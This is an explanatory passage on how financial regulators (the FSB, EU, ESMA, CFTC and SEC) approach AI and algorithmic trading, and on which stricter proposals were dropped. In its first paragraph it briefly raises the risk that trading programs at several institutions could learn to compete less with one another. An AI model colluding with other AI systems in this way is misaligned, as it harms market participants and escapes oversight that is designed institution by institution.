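The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central banks, regulators and finance ministries from the largest economies, consulted in June 2026 on sound practices for adopting AI. Business Quarter counts 12 practices, including ones on management oversight, model governance, testing and incident handling. The FSB cannot make binding rules. Its practices could improve how each institution runs its own systems, but trading programs at several well-run institutions could still learn to compete less with one another.

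The EU relies mainly on its existing rules for algorithmic trading and market abuse. Its AI Act puts the strictest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. In finance, these include deciding who can borrow and pricing life and health insurance, but not trading. In 2024 guidance on services for retail investors, the European Securities and Markets Authority said that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them.

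American regulators have also preferred to apply existing rules, and have dropped some stricter proposals. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, proposed detailed rules for algorithmic traders that would have given it easier access to their source code. It withdrew the plan in 2020 and adopted general principles that require exchanges to prevent and limit disruption. In December 2024 CFTC staff told firms that their legal duties still apply when they use AI. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposal on brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology, although that proposal concerned conflicts of interest with clients and would not have closed the gap over intent.
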